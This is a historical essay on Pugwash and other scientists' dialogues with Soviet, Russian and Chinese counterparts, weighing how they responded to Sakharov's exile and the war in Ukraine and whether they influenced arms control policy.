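Pugwash had faced a similar test after Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Paul Doty wrote a paper criticizing both the invasion and the American war in Vietnam. This was close to what Sakharov later asked for. Doty could do it because an individual's paper, unlike a conference statement, did not need Soviet approval.

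The paper does not seem to have ended Doty's dealings with his Soviet colleagues. He attended both Geneva workshops in 1980 alongside Pavlichenko, a retired Soviet general and a member of the Central Committee. This counts against the claim that speaking plainly necessarily ends the dialogue. But one case cannot prove that criticism is safe, especially as Doty was an American with useful connections who had also criticized his own government.

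Pugwash itself carried on much as before. Its second conference after the invasion of Czechoslovakia met at Sochi, on the Soviet Black Sea coast, from 22 to 27 October 1969, according to the programme in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR*. A Czechoslovak scientist who had lost his post in the purges after the invasion could reasonably have concluded that his colleagues abroad no longer objected to it. But the first official talks on limiting strategic weapons opened in Helsinki three weeks after the Sochi conference, and a boycott would have cut off Western scientists from their Soviet counterparts just as the American and Soviet governments were beginning to negotiate.

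### What each kind of response achieved

Other scientific organizations were much more willing to protest about Sakharov, so it is possible to compare the results.

In 1973 the Soviet press attacked Sakharov so fiercely that many people in the West expected him to be arrested or exiled. The US National Academy of Sciences threatened to stop cooperating in exchanges, a threat that FAS said had amazed observers. Time reported that protests in America and Europe had subdued the campaign, at least temporarily. In the introduction to Sakharov's pamphlet, its publisher, the International League for Human Rights, gave some of the credit to a forceful letter from Philip Handler, the academy's president, to his Soviet counterpart.

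The academy went further in 1980 and suspended joint symposia, seminars and workshops with the Soviet Academy for six months, as *US academy suspends exchanges with Soviet Union* reported. In *FAS Adopts Sakharov* (1980), the executive committee of the Federation of American Scientists asked American scientists to consider refusing all exchanges until Sakharov regained his political rights. Sakharov stayed in Gorky until December 1986.

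The difference probably lay in what Moscow stood to lose. In 1973 it wanted economic cooperation with the West, which the protests threatened. By early 1980 President Carter had cut grain sales and the Senate had shelved SALT II, so a few cancelled seminars added little to the pressure.

Scientists could also protest without staying away from meetings. Before a 1980 scientific forum under the Helsinki agreement, Handler and the émigré scientist Valentin Turchin exchanged published letters about a boycott. The forum took place, and national delegates sent the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, a telegram urging Sakharov's return. The telegram, which appears in a U.S. congressional hearing record, did not free him either.

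A plea at a meeting may have helped free Sakharov. The Soviet chemist Vitalii Goldansky told Spencer that he began working for Sakharov's return after a Canadian, Erik Fawcett, argued for it at a Moscow forum. The story is second-hand, and the dates may not fit. Rotblat thought the Canadians had attended the second of two forums. If this was the one in February 1987, Sakharov was already free and spoke there, telling the delegates that arms reductions required progress on human rights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sakharov Links Human Rights to Arms Cuts* (1987). Goldansky's account can be right only if Fawcett spoke before Sakharov's release. The decision was in any case Mikhail Gorbachev's, and he had his own reasons for wanting to look more liberal.

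| Response | Example | What followed | How much credit it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public protest and a threat to stop cooperating | National Academy, 1973 | The press campaign subsided | Probably some, but Western governments protested too |
| Suspension | National Academy, 1980 | Sakharov stayed in exile for almost seven years | None visible |
| Public support for a limited demand | The 1981 hunger strike | Alexeyeva could emigrate | Probably a lot, together with the fast itself |
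| Private conversations | Pugwash, winter of 1981–82 | No known result | None for Alexeyeva, if the dates are right |
| A plea at a meeting in Moscow | Fawcett | Goldansky says he took up the case | Unclear |
| Continued contact without public protest | Pugwash's Geneva workshops from 1980 | Soviet and American experts discussed problems in the official missile talks, according to Physics Today | None for Sakharov |

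Public pressure worked best when the demand was small and the Soviet government still wanted something from the West. Private appeals are harder to judge, because a successful one may leave no record. The League also believed that world attention had deterred harsher treatment of Sakharov, which is plausible but impossible to check.

The fear that protest would endanger the delegates had some basis. Rotblat recalled that people who spoke up sometimes stopped coming, and he presumed that speaking up was the reason. But they had got into trouble for what they themselves said. A Western scientist who demanded that a Soviet colleague condemn the exile in open session would have put him at risk. Writing to Brezhnev or a newspaper required nothing from the colleague.

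### The Russian committee since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 raised the same questions. The Russian Pugwash Committee operates under the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The committee's chairman, Mikhail Kovalchuk, is also president of the Kurchatov Institute, the nuclear research centre that Aleksandrov directed when he attended the 1960 conference. The committee publishes its blog on the website of the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Foreign Ministry helped to found.

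Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Pugwash (2022) issued a statement signed by its president, Sergio Duarte, and its secretary-general, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino. They said the invasion should be reversed and cited the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. This was much plainer than anything in the 1980 workshop reports. But the settlement they proposed included recognizing Crimea as part of Russia, keeping Ukraine neutral and out of NATO, and ending sanctions after a Russian withdrawal.

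Duarte and Cotta-Ramusino called the invasion the first significant Russian military intervention in Europe for more than fifty years. They were presumably counting from the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which leaves out Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. They justified recognizing the annexation by citing two referendums there, although the UN General Assembly had declared the 2014 vote invalid. In their defence, they were trying to describe terms that Moscow might accept while the fighting could perhaps still be stopped. But by publishing such terms as mediators on the third day of the invasion, they were offering Russia some of what it was fighting for. The Russian committee reposted the Pugwash statement on 28 February, perhaps more because of the concessions than because it was willing to hear criticism.

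Some national groups took a harder line. On 1 March the Canadian Pugwash Group strongly condemned the attack, supported Ukrainians in defending their country and called on Russia to withdraw from all Ukrainian territory. It wanted any settlement to start from Ukraine's sovereign independence, "free from armed coercion". The group did not mention the leadership's proposals, but its statement is hard to reconcile with them. Pugwash (2022) also published a declaration by its Argentine and Brazilian groups, who said the Russian intervention violated the UN Charter.

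In Russia, scientists and science journalists published an open letter against the war on the day it began (Committee of Concerned Scientists, *An open letter from Russian scientists and science journalists against the war*, 2022). On 4 March a new law made it a crime to spread what the state considered false information about its armed forces. Three days later, members of the Academy's Presidium issued their own statement, which the Russian Pugwash Committee posted as *Statement by members of the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences* (2022).

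They wrote that "many years of confrontation in Ukraine" had led to an acute military conflict, and they called for a ceasefire without saying who had attacked whom. They also urged foreign colleagues to keep cooperating and not to take positions dictated by politics. After 4 March, a Russian scientist's failure to condemn the war revealed little about what he thought, since most would have kept quiet whatever their views. But the new law did not require scientists to ask colleagues abroad to keep quiet as well.

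Russian and Ukrainian doctors in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) managed to agree on a text that month, which the Russian Pugwash Committee also posted. *A joint statement of IPPNW physicians in Russia and Ukraine* (2022) blamed the tragedy on the inability of "authorities" to speak to and understand each other. This was a large concession for the Ukrainian signatories, whose country was under attack, and probably the most that their Russian colleagues could safely sign.

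The leadership's later statements varied considerably. In June Pugwash (2022) wrote that the war had "many underlying motivations", and on 15 October Pugwash (2022) warned that Russia's annexation of occupied regions would worsen tensions. A year later the Council of Pugwash (2023) appealed in general terms for an end to hostilities and respect for international law, and the Russian committee reposted that appeal too. Pugwash's *Statement on the present risks of nuclear weapons use in world conflicts* (2024) was more direct, naming Russian officials and commentators who had talked about using nuclear weapons.

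Despite predictions of a rupture, the Russian committee evidently did not break with Pugwash over the early criticism, including the Canadian condemnation. This does not prove that the channel had any value, because reposting statements is easy and does not require anyone to talk.

Meanwhile the Russian state also used the connection. In December 2024 Kovalchuk presented a television programme with Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, as his guest, according to the Russian Pugwash Committee's *The "New World Reality" and the History of the Pugwash Movement* (2025). It included a presentation on Pugwash's history and the committee's work. Pugwash could not have prevented the broadcast, but it can decide whom to invite and how much discretion it owes each of them. A junior Russian physicist who says nothing about the war may need protection, but a Canadian group's condemnation of the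 invasion does not endanger Kovalchuk, who interviews ministers on national television.

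## Checking whether the meetings changed policy

Pugwash's restraint over Sakharov and Afghanistan is easier to defend if the meetings did some good. Supporters usually point to arms control treaties, especially the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. But governments sign treaties for many reasons, and scientists can discuss a subject for years without affecting what diplomats agree on.

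To show influence, a historian would ideally trace an idea from a meeting to a decision-maker, then find that the government changed its position in a way that nothing else explains better. At least some of the supporting documents should come from people who had no reason to exaggerate the meetings' importance.

The best-known Soviet document crediting Pugwash with influence on policy is a memorandum on the movement's first fifteen years. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, drafted it for the Academy Presidium in September 1972. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes his claim that governments had taken up several Pugwash proposals and used them in drafting treaties. Millionshchikov listed six: the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaties on the seabed and on biological weapons, the ABM Treaty, and the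 SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. As Evangelista and colleagues point out, he was trying to justify continued support from the state. He would probably have claimed a share in these treaties whether or not Pugwash had contributed to them.

The memorandum is better evidence of what the Soviet state wanted from Pugwash. In 1958 Topchiev had boasted to the Academy that the Soviet view had prevailed over Western opposition, whereas Millionshchikov boasted of agreements with the West. Millionshchikov also described the conferences more modestly, as a place where experts talked and could then "unofficially inform" the government bodies concerned. This description is more believable than his list of treaties and is roughly what the Western organizers had hoped for.

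Few better documents exist. Evangelista remarked that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (interview notes published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*), and Kraft (2018) still found that historians knew remarkably little about the impact of groups like Pugwash. Soviet scientists probably gave much of their advice orally, so the lack of a written record is only weak evidence that they gave none.

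### The test ban of 1963

The clearest link between a Pugwash meeting and the test ban negotiations concerns sealed seismic stations. Seismographs outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted instruments and inspectors on Soviet territory, but the Soviet government feared that the inspectors would be spies. At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists discussed automatic stations that would need no foreign crew and would be sealed in boxes that revealed any tampering. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three automatic stations on Soviet soil.

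The timing suggests that the scientists had some influence, but instruments on Soviet territory were not a new idea. In the summer of 1958, according to von Hippel, official teams of British, American and Soviet scientists had agreed in Geneva on a system of monitoring stations inside the countries concerned. When diplomats began to negotiate that autumn, the American delegation presented new evidence that the system might need more stations. It also asked whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground hole. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that the Americans would change their position on purely scientific grounds. The sealed boxes could avoid part of this dispute by providing measurements without foreign staff.

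They did not produce the treaty, however. The two governments could not agree on inspections, so they left underground tests out of the ban. Neither needed instruments on the other's territory to monitor the tests that were banned. The Pugwash idea that seems to have reached Khrushchev therefore concerned underground tests, the part of the negotiations that failed.

Many other things could also explain the treaty. The public had feared fallout for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Pugwash was also not the only unofficial channel. The historian Allen Pietrobon has written about the role of Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders.

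In the July 1964 Pugwash Newsletter, the science journalist John Maddox credited the official Eighteen-Nation disarmament conference in Geneva with keeping the test ban talks alive in late 1962. He also noted a "close correspondence" between the concepts discussed there and at Pugwash. This correspondence does not show that Pugwash influenced the Geneva negotiations, because Maddox had just explained that Pugwash participants often discussed them. The ideas would have been similar even if no diplomat had read a Pugwash paper.

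Pugwash probably made it easier for Khrushchev to offer the automatic stations, and it gave scientists on both sides practice in discussing verification. But the 1963 treaty would probably have succeeded without Pugwash.

### The argument against missile defences

Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists objected to them because they thought an attacker could defeat the defences fairly cheaply, and that building them would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe.

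Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and a surprise attack destroys 80 percent of the victim's missiles. If neither country has missile defences and A attacks first, B still has 200 missiles and can destroy many of A's cities, which deters A from attacking.

Now suppose A builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads. It is nearly useless if B attacks first, because 800 of B's 1,000 warheads get through. But if A attacks first, B has only 200 warheads left, and A's defence can stop all of them. In a crisis, A would be more tempted to strike, and B, knowing this, might strike before it lost its missiles.

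B could also build more missiles. To get 200 warheads through A's defence after a surprise attack, it would need 400 surviving missiles. If A's attack could still destroy 80 percent of B's missiles, B would have to start with 2,000, twice as many as before. A would then feel threatened by B's larger force and build more missiles or better defences. A defence that seems harmless can speed up the arms race and make war more likely in a crisis.

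Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) describes how a community of American strategists and scientists developed this way of thinking before it spread to the Soviet Union. Pugwash helped spread the argument but did not invent it. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race.

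Their Soviet colleagues were not persuaded at first. Rani explains in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study for philanthropists interested in Track II dialogue, that the argument was unfamiliar because the Soviet military still wanted to be able to strike first if it thought an American attack was coming. Someone with that plan would not object to defences on the grounds that they help the side that strikes first.

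### The study group that grew out of Pugwash

Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the Pugwash conferences were useful for making contact but that the scientists needed a smaller group to affect policy. At the 1960 Moscow conference, they proposed a joint Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, similar to an idea Topchiev had taken to Khrushchev in 1958. Paul Doty led the American side from 1962 until the group ended in 1975.

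The group first met from 8 to 19 June 1964 in Massachusetts, with money from the Ford Foundation. The five Soviet participants were Millionshchikov, Emelyanov, the physicist Leonid Sedov, General Nikolai Talensky and Pavlichenko. The Americans included Kistiakowsky and Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who later dealt with Moscow over missile defence as President Nixon's national security adviser. Wiesner and Ruina attended part of the meeting. The discussions were private and mostly technical. Another American member, the physicist Richard Garwin, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that the group also met at the Presidium of the Soviet Academy. The Americans thus made their case in the offices of the body that had written the Soviet directives.

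There is reasonably good evidence that the meetings persuaded at least one important person. According to Rani, the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, almost certainly Millionshchikov, was deeply sceptical of the case against missile defences in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after some informal meetings thought those meetings had changed his mind. They were pleased with the result and may have overestimated their own part in it. He may also have seemed more sympathetic than he was out of politeness to his hosts.

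The better evidence comes from a 1967 conference where a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against them. Soviet delegates normally had good reason to agree with each other in front of foreigners. Their open disagreement suggests that the scientist meant what he said, and that the Soviet government had not settled the question or at least was not enforcing a common position. Rani, relying on Evangelista's research, reports that Soviet political leaders learned of the dispute.

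Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich later helped persuade their government. Both were well placed, since Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Academy and Artsimovich ran the Soviet fusion programme. What they told the leaders, and when, is much less clear.

### Rival explanations of the ABM Treaty

The Soviet leaders took a long time to change their minds about missile defences. In June 1967, three years after the study group's first meeting, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the argument against them to Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it. A year later the Soviet government said it was willing to discuss limits, and in May 1972 it signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defensive sites.

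Kubbig credits Pugwash and the study group with a major part in what he calls a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position. The position did change, as the scientists had urged, but the United States had also announced its own missile defence, Sentinel, in September 1967. A Soviet leader who still believed in missile defences might have wanted to limit them because he expected the American ones to be better. The timing also fits this explanation fairly well, since the announcement came between Kosygin's refusal and the Soviet offer to talk.

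| Why the Soviet leaders may have accepted limits | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet scientists passed on the American argument | Millionshchikov's apparent change of mind, and the scientists' access to leaders | Very little record of what they told the leaders |
| American officials made the same argument directly | McNamara at Glassboro, and later the official talks | Kosygin was unconvinced in 1967 |
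| The leaders thought defences would not work | Soviet projects had failed | How pessimistic the leaders were is unclear |
| The leaders wanted an arms control success | It would improve relations with Washington | They could have sought a success elsewhere |
| The leaders feared falling behind | Adler notes that they saw a strong American lead in technology | It doesn't explain why some Soviet scientists had favoured limits earlier |

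The leaders' own statements are weak evidence that they believed the American argument. Soviet officials adopted it in public and in private messages to Washington, but as Rani notes, they may only have been using language the Americans would like. They would probably have said the same things if they had merely wanted a treaty. Their signing of the ABM Treaty is also poor evidence of what they believed. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) treats the treaty as serving several purposes at once, including stability and the search for advantage.

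Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. In one, Soviet technical advisers had all given up on missile defences, so the leaders lost little by limiting them and did not need the stability argument to persuade them. In the other, some optimism about the technology remained, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. If these are the right alternatives, the chance that the stability argument was necessary is about one half. It is lower if the leaders would have learned the argument from American officials anyway.

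This estimate may slightly understate Pugwash's influence, because the American scientists had also argued that missile defences would not work. They may have added to the Soviet advisers' pessimism as well as to their worries about stability. But Soviet engineers had been struggling with missile defences for years and already knew that the problem was difficult.

A commenter on the study noticed that Rani rates the evidence of influence on the Soviet government as weak, yet concludes that Track II dialogue can have very large effects. In reply to another commenter, Rani argued more narrowly that Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviets to propose extensive limits with any enthusiasm, but that an agreement might have emerged from the bargaining without it. The first of these claims is harder to accept than the second, because fear of American technology could also have made the Soviets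 enthusiastic.

The same commenter worried that researchers study Pugwash because it is famous for succeeding. This is a serious problem for estimating what an ordinary dialogue achieves, but it matters less for learning how a dialogue can affect policy at all. The evidence is useful for the second purpose because extended contact changed the minds of some scientists close to power, at a time when their leaders had other reasons to listen.

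Even if the meetings deserved full credit for the treaty, their achievement would be smaller than the treaty's fame suggests. Rani thinks the treaty improved relations but had only a small direct effect on the arms race. The number of Soviet warheads kept rising rapidly after 1972, and neither country had been about to build an effective defence against a full attack by the other.

### Velikhov's committee

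In March 1983 President Reagan announced that the United States would develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. The plan became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. That spring, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Velikhov had succeeded Millionshchikov as an Academy vice-president and Artsimovich as head of the fusion programme. Most of the committee's members were senior Academy scientists, and Americans could easily see that it had official backing.

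Velikhov told von Hippel, then chairman of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), that he wanted to reopen the discussion of missile defence with the roles reversed. Soviet scientists would now try to convince the American government through American scientists. A hostile observer could have described a propaganda campaign in much the same way.

The committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, the committee reminded them that Americans had helped persuade leading Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that such defences were futile and would speed up the arms race. The letter supports the account of how the ABM Treaty came about, though Velikhov's group had an obvious reason to flatter the Americans. FAS accepted an invitation to Moscow in November 1983,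 despite taking part in a partial boycott over Sakharov.

Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led several studies for the committee. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, the studies recommended that the Soviet Union develop much cheaper ways of defeating SDI instead of copying it. The committee published its conclusions in Russian and English in 1986. Some Soviet citizens wrote angry letters demanding that its members be prosecuted for revealing how their country would neutralize the American system.

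Von Hippel calls the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible". He liked these men and worked with them, so his admission is credible. He thinks they had more influence at home, where they helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, to announce that he would not build a Soviet version of SDI. Cost was also a good reason not to build one, and Gorbachev might have refused without the scientists. But they did give him a specific alternative and technical arguments for it.

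The evidence is better for a proposed ban on weapons that attack satellites. Velikhov discussed such a ban with Garwin in early 1983, at a meeting of committees from the two countries' academies. In August the Soviet Union halted its tests of these weapons and submitted a draft treaty to the United Nations. Von Hippel writes that the draft owed a good deal to a model treaty by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried. A reader can check this claim without Soviet archives by comparing the two texts. But no treaty resulted, and the proposal was also good publicity against SDI.

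The Americans sometimes gave the Soviets political advice as well. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of FAS told them to stop insisting that there could be no disarmament while SDI continued. Evangelista quotes him as saying that if both sides reduced their offensive weapons, there would be "no political support for Star Wars" in the United States. Although Dodd would have been appalled to hear an American explain to Soviet scientists how to defeat a president's defence programme, Stone was advising them to accept deep cuts in Soviet weapons, which Reagan also said he wanted.

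### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration declined. American opponents of a complete test ban had long argued that the Soviets might conduct small underground tests that no one outside the country could detect, so Gorbachev had a strong interest in showing that he would accept monitoring. Von Hippel describes what followed in detail.

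At a meeting in Copenhagen in September 1985, Velikhov suggested to him that the Soviet government might let an outside group install seismic instruments. Several people in the West had similar plans. Early in 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization, wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev to propose private monitoring stations in both countries. When Cochran learned that the Soviet Foreign Ministry would not accept the proposal, he was ready to give up.

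Stone suggested trying the Academy instead. In March, Cochran met a Soviet delegation under Sagdeev in Virginia, and the delegation liked the idea. In April, von Hippel went with an international group of parliamentarians to see the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements over tea and biscuits and left. Von Hippel could not tell whether they had accomplished anything, so he proposed that they also see Velikhov. Velikhov first asked whether they had any good ideas, and they agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow in May.

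The workshop led to an agreement between NRDC and the Soviet Academy to set up three stations around the main test site in each country. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

This was excellent propaganda for Gorbachev, who could present himself as a leader who had stopped testing and let in American scientists, while Reagan would do neither. Von Hippel thinks the project probably had more political impact than the halt in testing itself. Moscow agreed to it largely for the publicity.

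The critic would have been wrong to dismiss it for that reason. The seismologists used their own instruments, so they did not have to trust Velikhov, and their data helped them design a network for monitoring a ban on all but the smallest underground tests. Their presence was also direct evidence that the Soviet government would tolerate American monitoring close to a sensitive military site. The directives of the 1950s had told delegates to dismiss Western concerns about controls, but the Soviet government acted on those concerns by allowing the stations.

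The desire for good publicity may even have made the project possible, since a government with nothing to gain would probably have left the matter to its Foreign Ministry. An organizer can use that desire by asking a state-backed group for something valuable whatever the group's motives, such as measurements or access to a site. The other side then gets more than a joint statement, even though the state may also get its headlines.

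The project's three stations could not establish that the Soviet Union would obey a future treaty, and the Soviet government could still expel the seismologists it had admitted. The agreement was also with private Americans, so it bound neither government to a test ban. But in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with inspections on each other's territory. That treaty had its own long history, and little of the credit for it belongs to the stations, but they did give the Americans an early, practical reason to think that Soviet promises about inspection might be serious.

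Pugwash did not organize the project, and Velikhov's committee was a separate body. Pugwash deserves only indirect credit, for helping to start contacts between American and Soviet scientists when there were hardly any others.

### Influence through official connections

Cochran's proposal failed at the Foreign Ministry but then succeeded through Velikhov at the Academy, who had a personal relationship with Gorbachev. Western critics distrusted Soviet scientists for such connections, but without his, Velikhov could have done little to help Cochran.

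Khrushchev had played a similar role in the early years. In his commentary in Kraft and Sachse, Evangelista reports finding in Soviet Foreign Ministry files that officials much preferred openly pro-communist peace organizations to Pugwash. Khrushchev overruled them after Szilard won him over. This evidence is valuable because it comes from officials who were unenthusiastic about Pugwash, but it concerns Khrushchev's support for the meetings, not a change in his nuclear policy.

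The connections also helped with an idea that did come from Pugwash. For several years, West European researchers had used Pugwash workshops to develop what they called non-offensive defence, which meant reducing tanks and other weapons suited to attack. In February 1987 they presented it to Gorbachev's advisers at a forum in Moscow that Velikhov had organized. Three of them and von Hippel were then invited to write to Gorbachev about it. In late 1988 Gorbachev decided to remove 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, about half the Soviet total there. Von Hippel thinks such advice probably helped provide the intellectual basis for the decision. He helped write the letter, so he is hardly neutral, and the Soviet Union also badly needed to save money. But the idea can be traced from the workshops to Gorbachev's advisers, and no one has shown a similar link for most of the treaties on Millionshchikov's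 list.

Sceptics have good arguments against giving the scientists too much credit. According to the publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, the fullest study of the question, many observers consider their influence negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. Evangelista also takes account of the cost of the arms race, the rough equality of the two arsenals and the fear of war. He concludes, according to a library summary of the book, that activists and scientists "at times played a crucial role" in encouraging moderate Soviet policies. The scientists did best when a leader already had reasons to want what they were proposing, and had much less success in persuading one who did not, such as Kosygin in 1967.

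Scientists also had better access to leaders in Moscow than in Washington. Evangelista attributes this to Soviet leaders' respect for them, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for the government's attention. Velikhov's committee ran into this difficulty when it tried to use American scientists to stop SDI. They could publish articles and testify to Congress but had little influence on Reagan.

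Dodd's staff warned in 1961 that Soviet scientists would use Pugwash to change American nuclear policy. Most of the influence that historians have documented was American influence on Soviet policy. The case against missile defences, the model treaty on satellite weapons and the seismic stations near the Soviet test site were all largely American ideas, and the Soviet government adopted or accepted each of them in some form. This evidence may be somewhat one-sided, because much of it comes from Evangelista, who was mainly interested in the effect on the Soviet side.

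## China's record in dialogues between scientists

Chinese scientists attended Pugwash from 1957 to 1960 and then stayed away until 1985, while Soviet scientists kept attending even when relations with Washington were at their worst. Some Chinese scientists gave prepared speeches, as Soviet scientists did, but for most of the Cold War the harder problem for organizers was getting the Chinese to attend.

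### Zhou Peiyuan and Dorothy Hodgkin

Zhou Peiyuan, a theoretical physicist at Peking University, attended the first conference, was the only Chinese participant at Lac Beauport in 1958 and Baden in 1959, and led the Chinese delegation to Moscow in 1960. The historian Gordon Barrett writes in *Minding the Gap* (2020), a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's volume, that Chinese foreign affairs officials selected Zhou for these conferences, prepared him and debriefed him afterwards. He therefore took part under state direction, as Topchiev did.

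Officials in Beijing had turned against Pugwash some months before the Moscow conference, partly because they thought other international organizations were more sympathetic to China and easier to influence. They also thought that the Soviets, Americans and British dominated Pugwash. Zhou supported this view that October, though Barrett suspects that he was going along with the prevailing political line. China sent a delegation to Moscow mainly to keep up the appearance of unity with the Soviet Union, although the two countries were already falling out.

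The Americans' break with Cyrus Eaton made matters worse, because he was popular in Beijing for attacking American policy towards China. In 1962 Chinese officials cited the attempts to get rid of him as evidence of "reactionary" American influence over the conferences.

After 1960 China did not answer Pugwash's invitations. In 1965 Alexander Rich asked Dorothy Hodgkin, who later became Pugwash's president, for help. She had visited China in 1959 and had friends among its scientists. Her husband worked for the government of Ghana, where China had an influential ambassador, Huang Hua. She sounded out Huang and the Ghanaian president, Kwame Nkrumah, and by autumn the plan was for the Ghana Academy of Sciences to organize a small meeting early in 1966, with no mention of Pugwash. In February a coup overthrew Nkrumah, and by November the Chinese embassy had closed.

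Barrett doubts that Beijing would have accepted anyway. The Americans wanted to discuss Vietnam and China's first atomic bomb, and Chinese officials would have recognized the people behind the invitation whatever name was on it.

Hodgkin tried again in February 1977, this time with a personal note to Zhou, whom she had visited in Beijing five years earlier. She hoped to get around the bureaucracy, but officials handled all of Zhou's foreign correspondence. His reply repeated what he had just published in the Chinese press about the Gang of Four, the radical leaders who had recently fallen from power, and said he could not travel that year. Hodgkin learned little from the letter about his own wishes, but she did learn that Chinese politics were still too unsettled for a return to Pugwash.

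Two years later the Soviets tried to use Pugwash against China. China had invaded northern Vietnam in February 1979, after Vietnam invaded China's ally Cambodia. Moisei Markov, chairman of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, urged Pugwash's leadership to appeal directly to the Chinese government, whose ideology, he wrote, "utterly contradicts" the movement's goals. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan ten months later. Hodgkin and her colleagues did not want to take sides over Vietnam, so they proposed a private meeting in London instead. Zhou insisted on including Cambodians, the Vietnamese ambassador in Paris wanted Chinese troops to withdraw first, and the meeting never took place.

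Zhou finally spoke more freely on 13 July 1979, during lunch in the canteen at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. He was eating with a group that included Victor Weisskopf, who introduced him to Pugwash's Martin Kaplan when Kaplan came by as if by chance. Zhou took Kaplan aside, ostensibly to apologize that he had no time to meet. In less than eight minutes he explained that an immediate return would cause great difficulties, but that China might soon attend one of the large conferences. He said small meetings on a particular dispute were unlikely to attract Chinese scientists, and suggested talking informally at big physics conferences, preferably with only two countries involved.

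Zhou's comments were much more useful than his letter, because Pugwash learned from them that it had been proposing the wrong kind of meeting for fifteen years. Kaplan's summary is the only record of these comments, but Zhou turned out to be right about the form of China's return, though wrong that it would happen soon.

China returned to Pugwash in July 1985, at Campinas in Brazil, as part of a state peace campaign before the United Nations' International Year of Peace. In June the government had helped launch the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, with Zhou as its first president. He took with him to Campinas Huang Zuqia, a physicist who had worked on the Chinese hydrogen bomb, and a participant from an organization with ties to the Communist Party's foreign affairs department. The Chinese embassy sent an observer. In his speech, Zhou repeated China's promise not to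 use nuclear weapons first and its claim, dating from 1964, that its bomb would break the superpowers' monopoly.

Barrett gives much credit to the personal ties that had survived China's absence from Pugwash. They probably made the return easier and helped it last, since Zhou joined the Pugwash Council and Beijing hosted the 1991 conference. But they don't explain its timing. The government went back when it had a peace campaign to promote and its relations with Moscow were improving. Lodovica Clavarino, one of the reviewers in Evangelista and colleagues, writes of the Chinese case that a regime can also influence a network of scientists. To win China back, Pugwash's leaders had offered to drop the Pugwash name, change the location and invite whomever Zhou required.

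### The academies' arms-control talks

In 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which held private discussions with Soviet scientists. Its chairman, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, wanted to hold similar discussions with the Chinese. He already advised the Chinese government on a particle collider in Beijing, so he had an uncontroversial reason to visit.

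Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, uses Panofsky's diary to describe how the talks began. The presidents of the two countries' academies of sciences arranged a meeting for 23 May 1988. Five days beforehand, Panofsky saw the names of the likely participants and called them "a somewhat frightening list", because several worked directly on atomic weapons. Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the Chinese weapons project, headed the list but did not attend. Panofsky thought the meeting went extremely well. It presumably helped that several of the leading Chinese participants had studied in the United States in the 1940s.

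The talks became a regular series. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that China's weapons laboratory took part through the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and knew many of the people involved. One of them was Hu Side, who ran the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which, despite its name, is the laboratory that designs China's nuclear weapons. The group was therefore no more independent of the state than Topchiev's had been, but Americans who wanted to know how China thought about its weapons could hardly have found better-informed partners.

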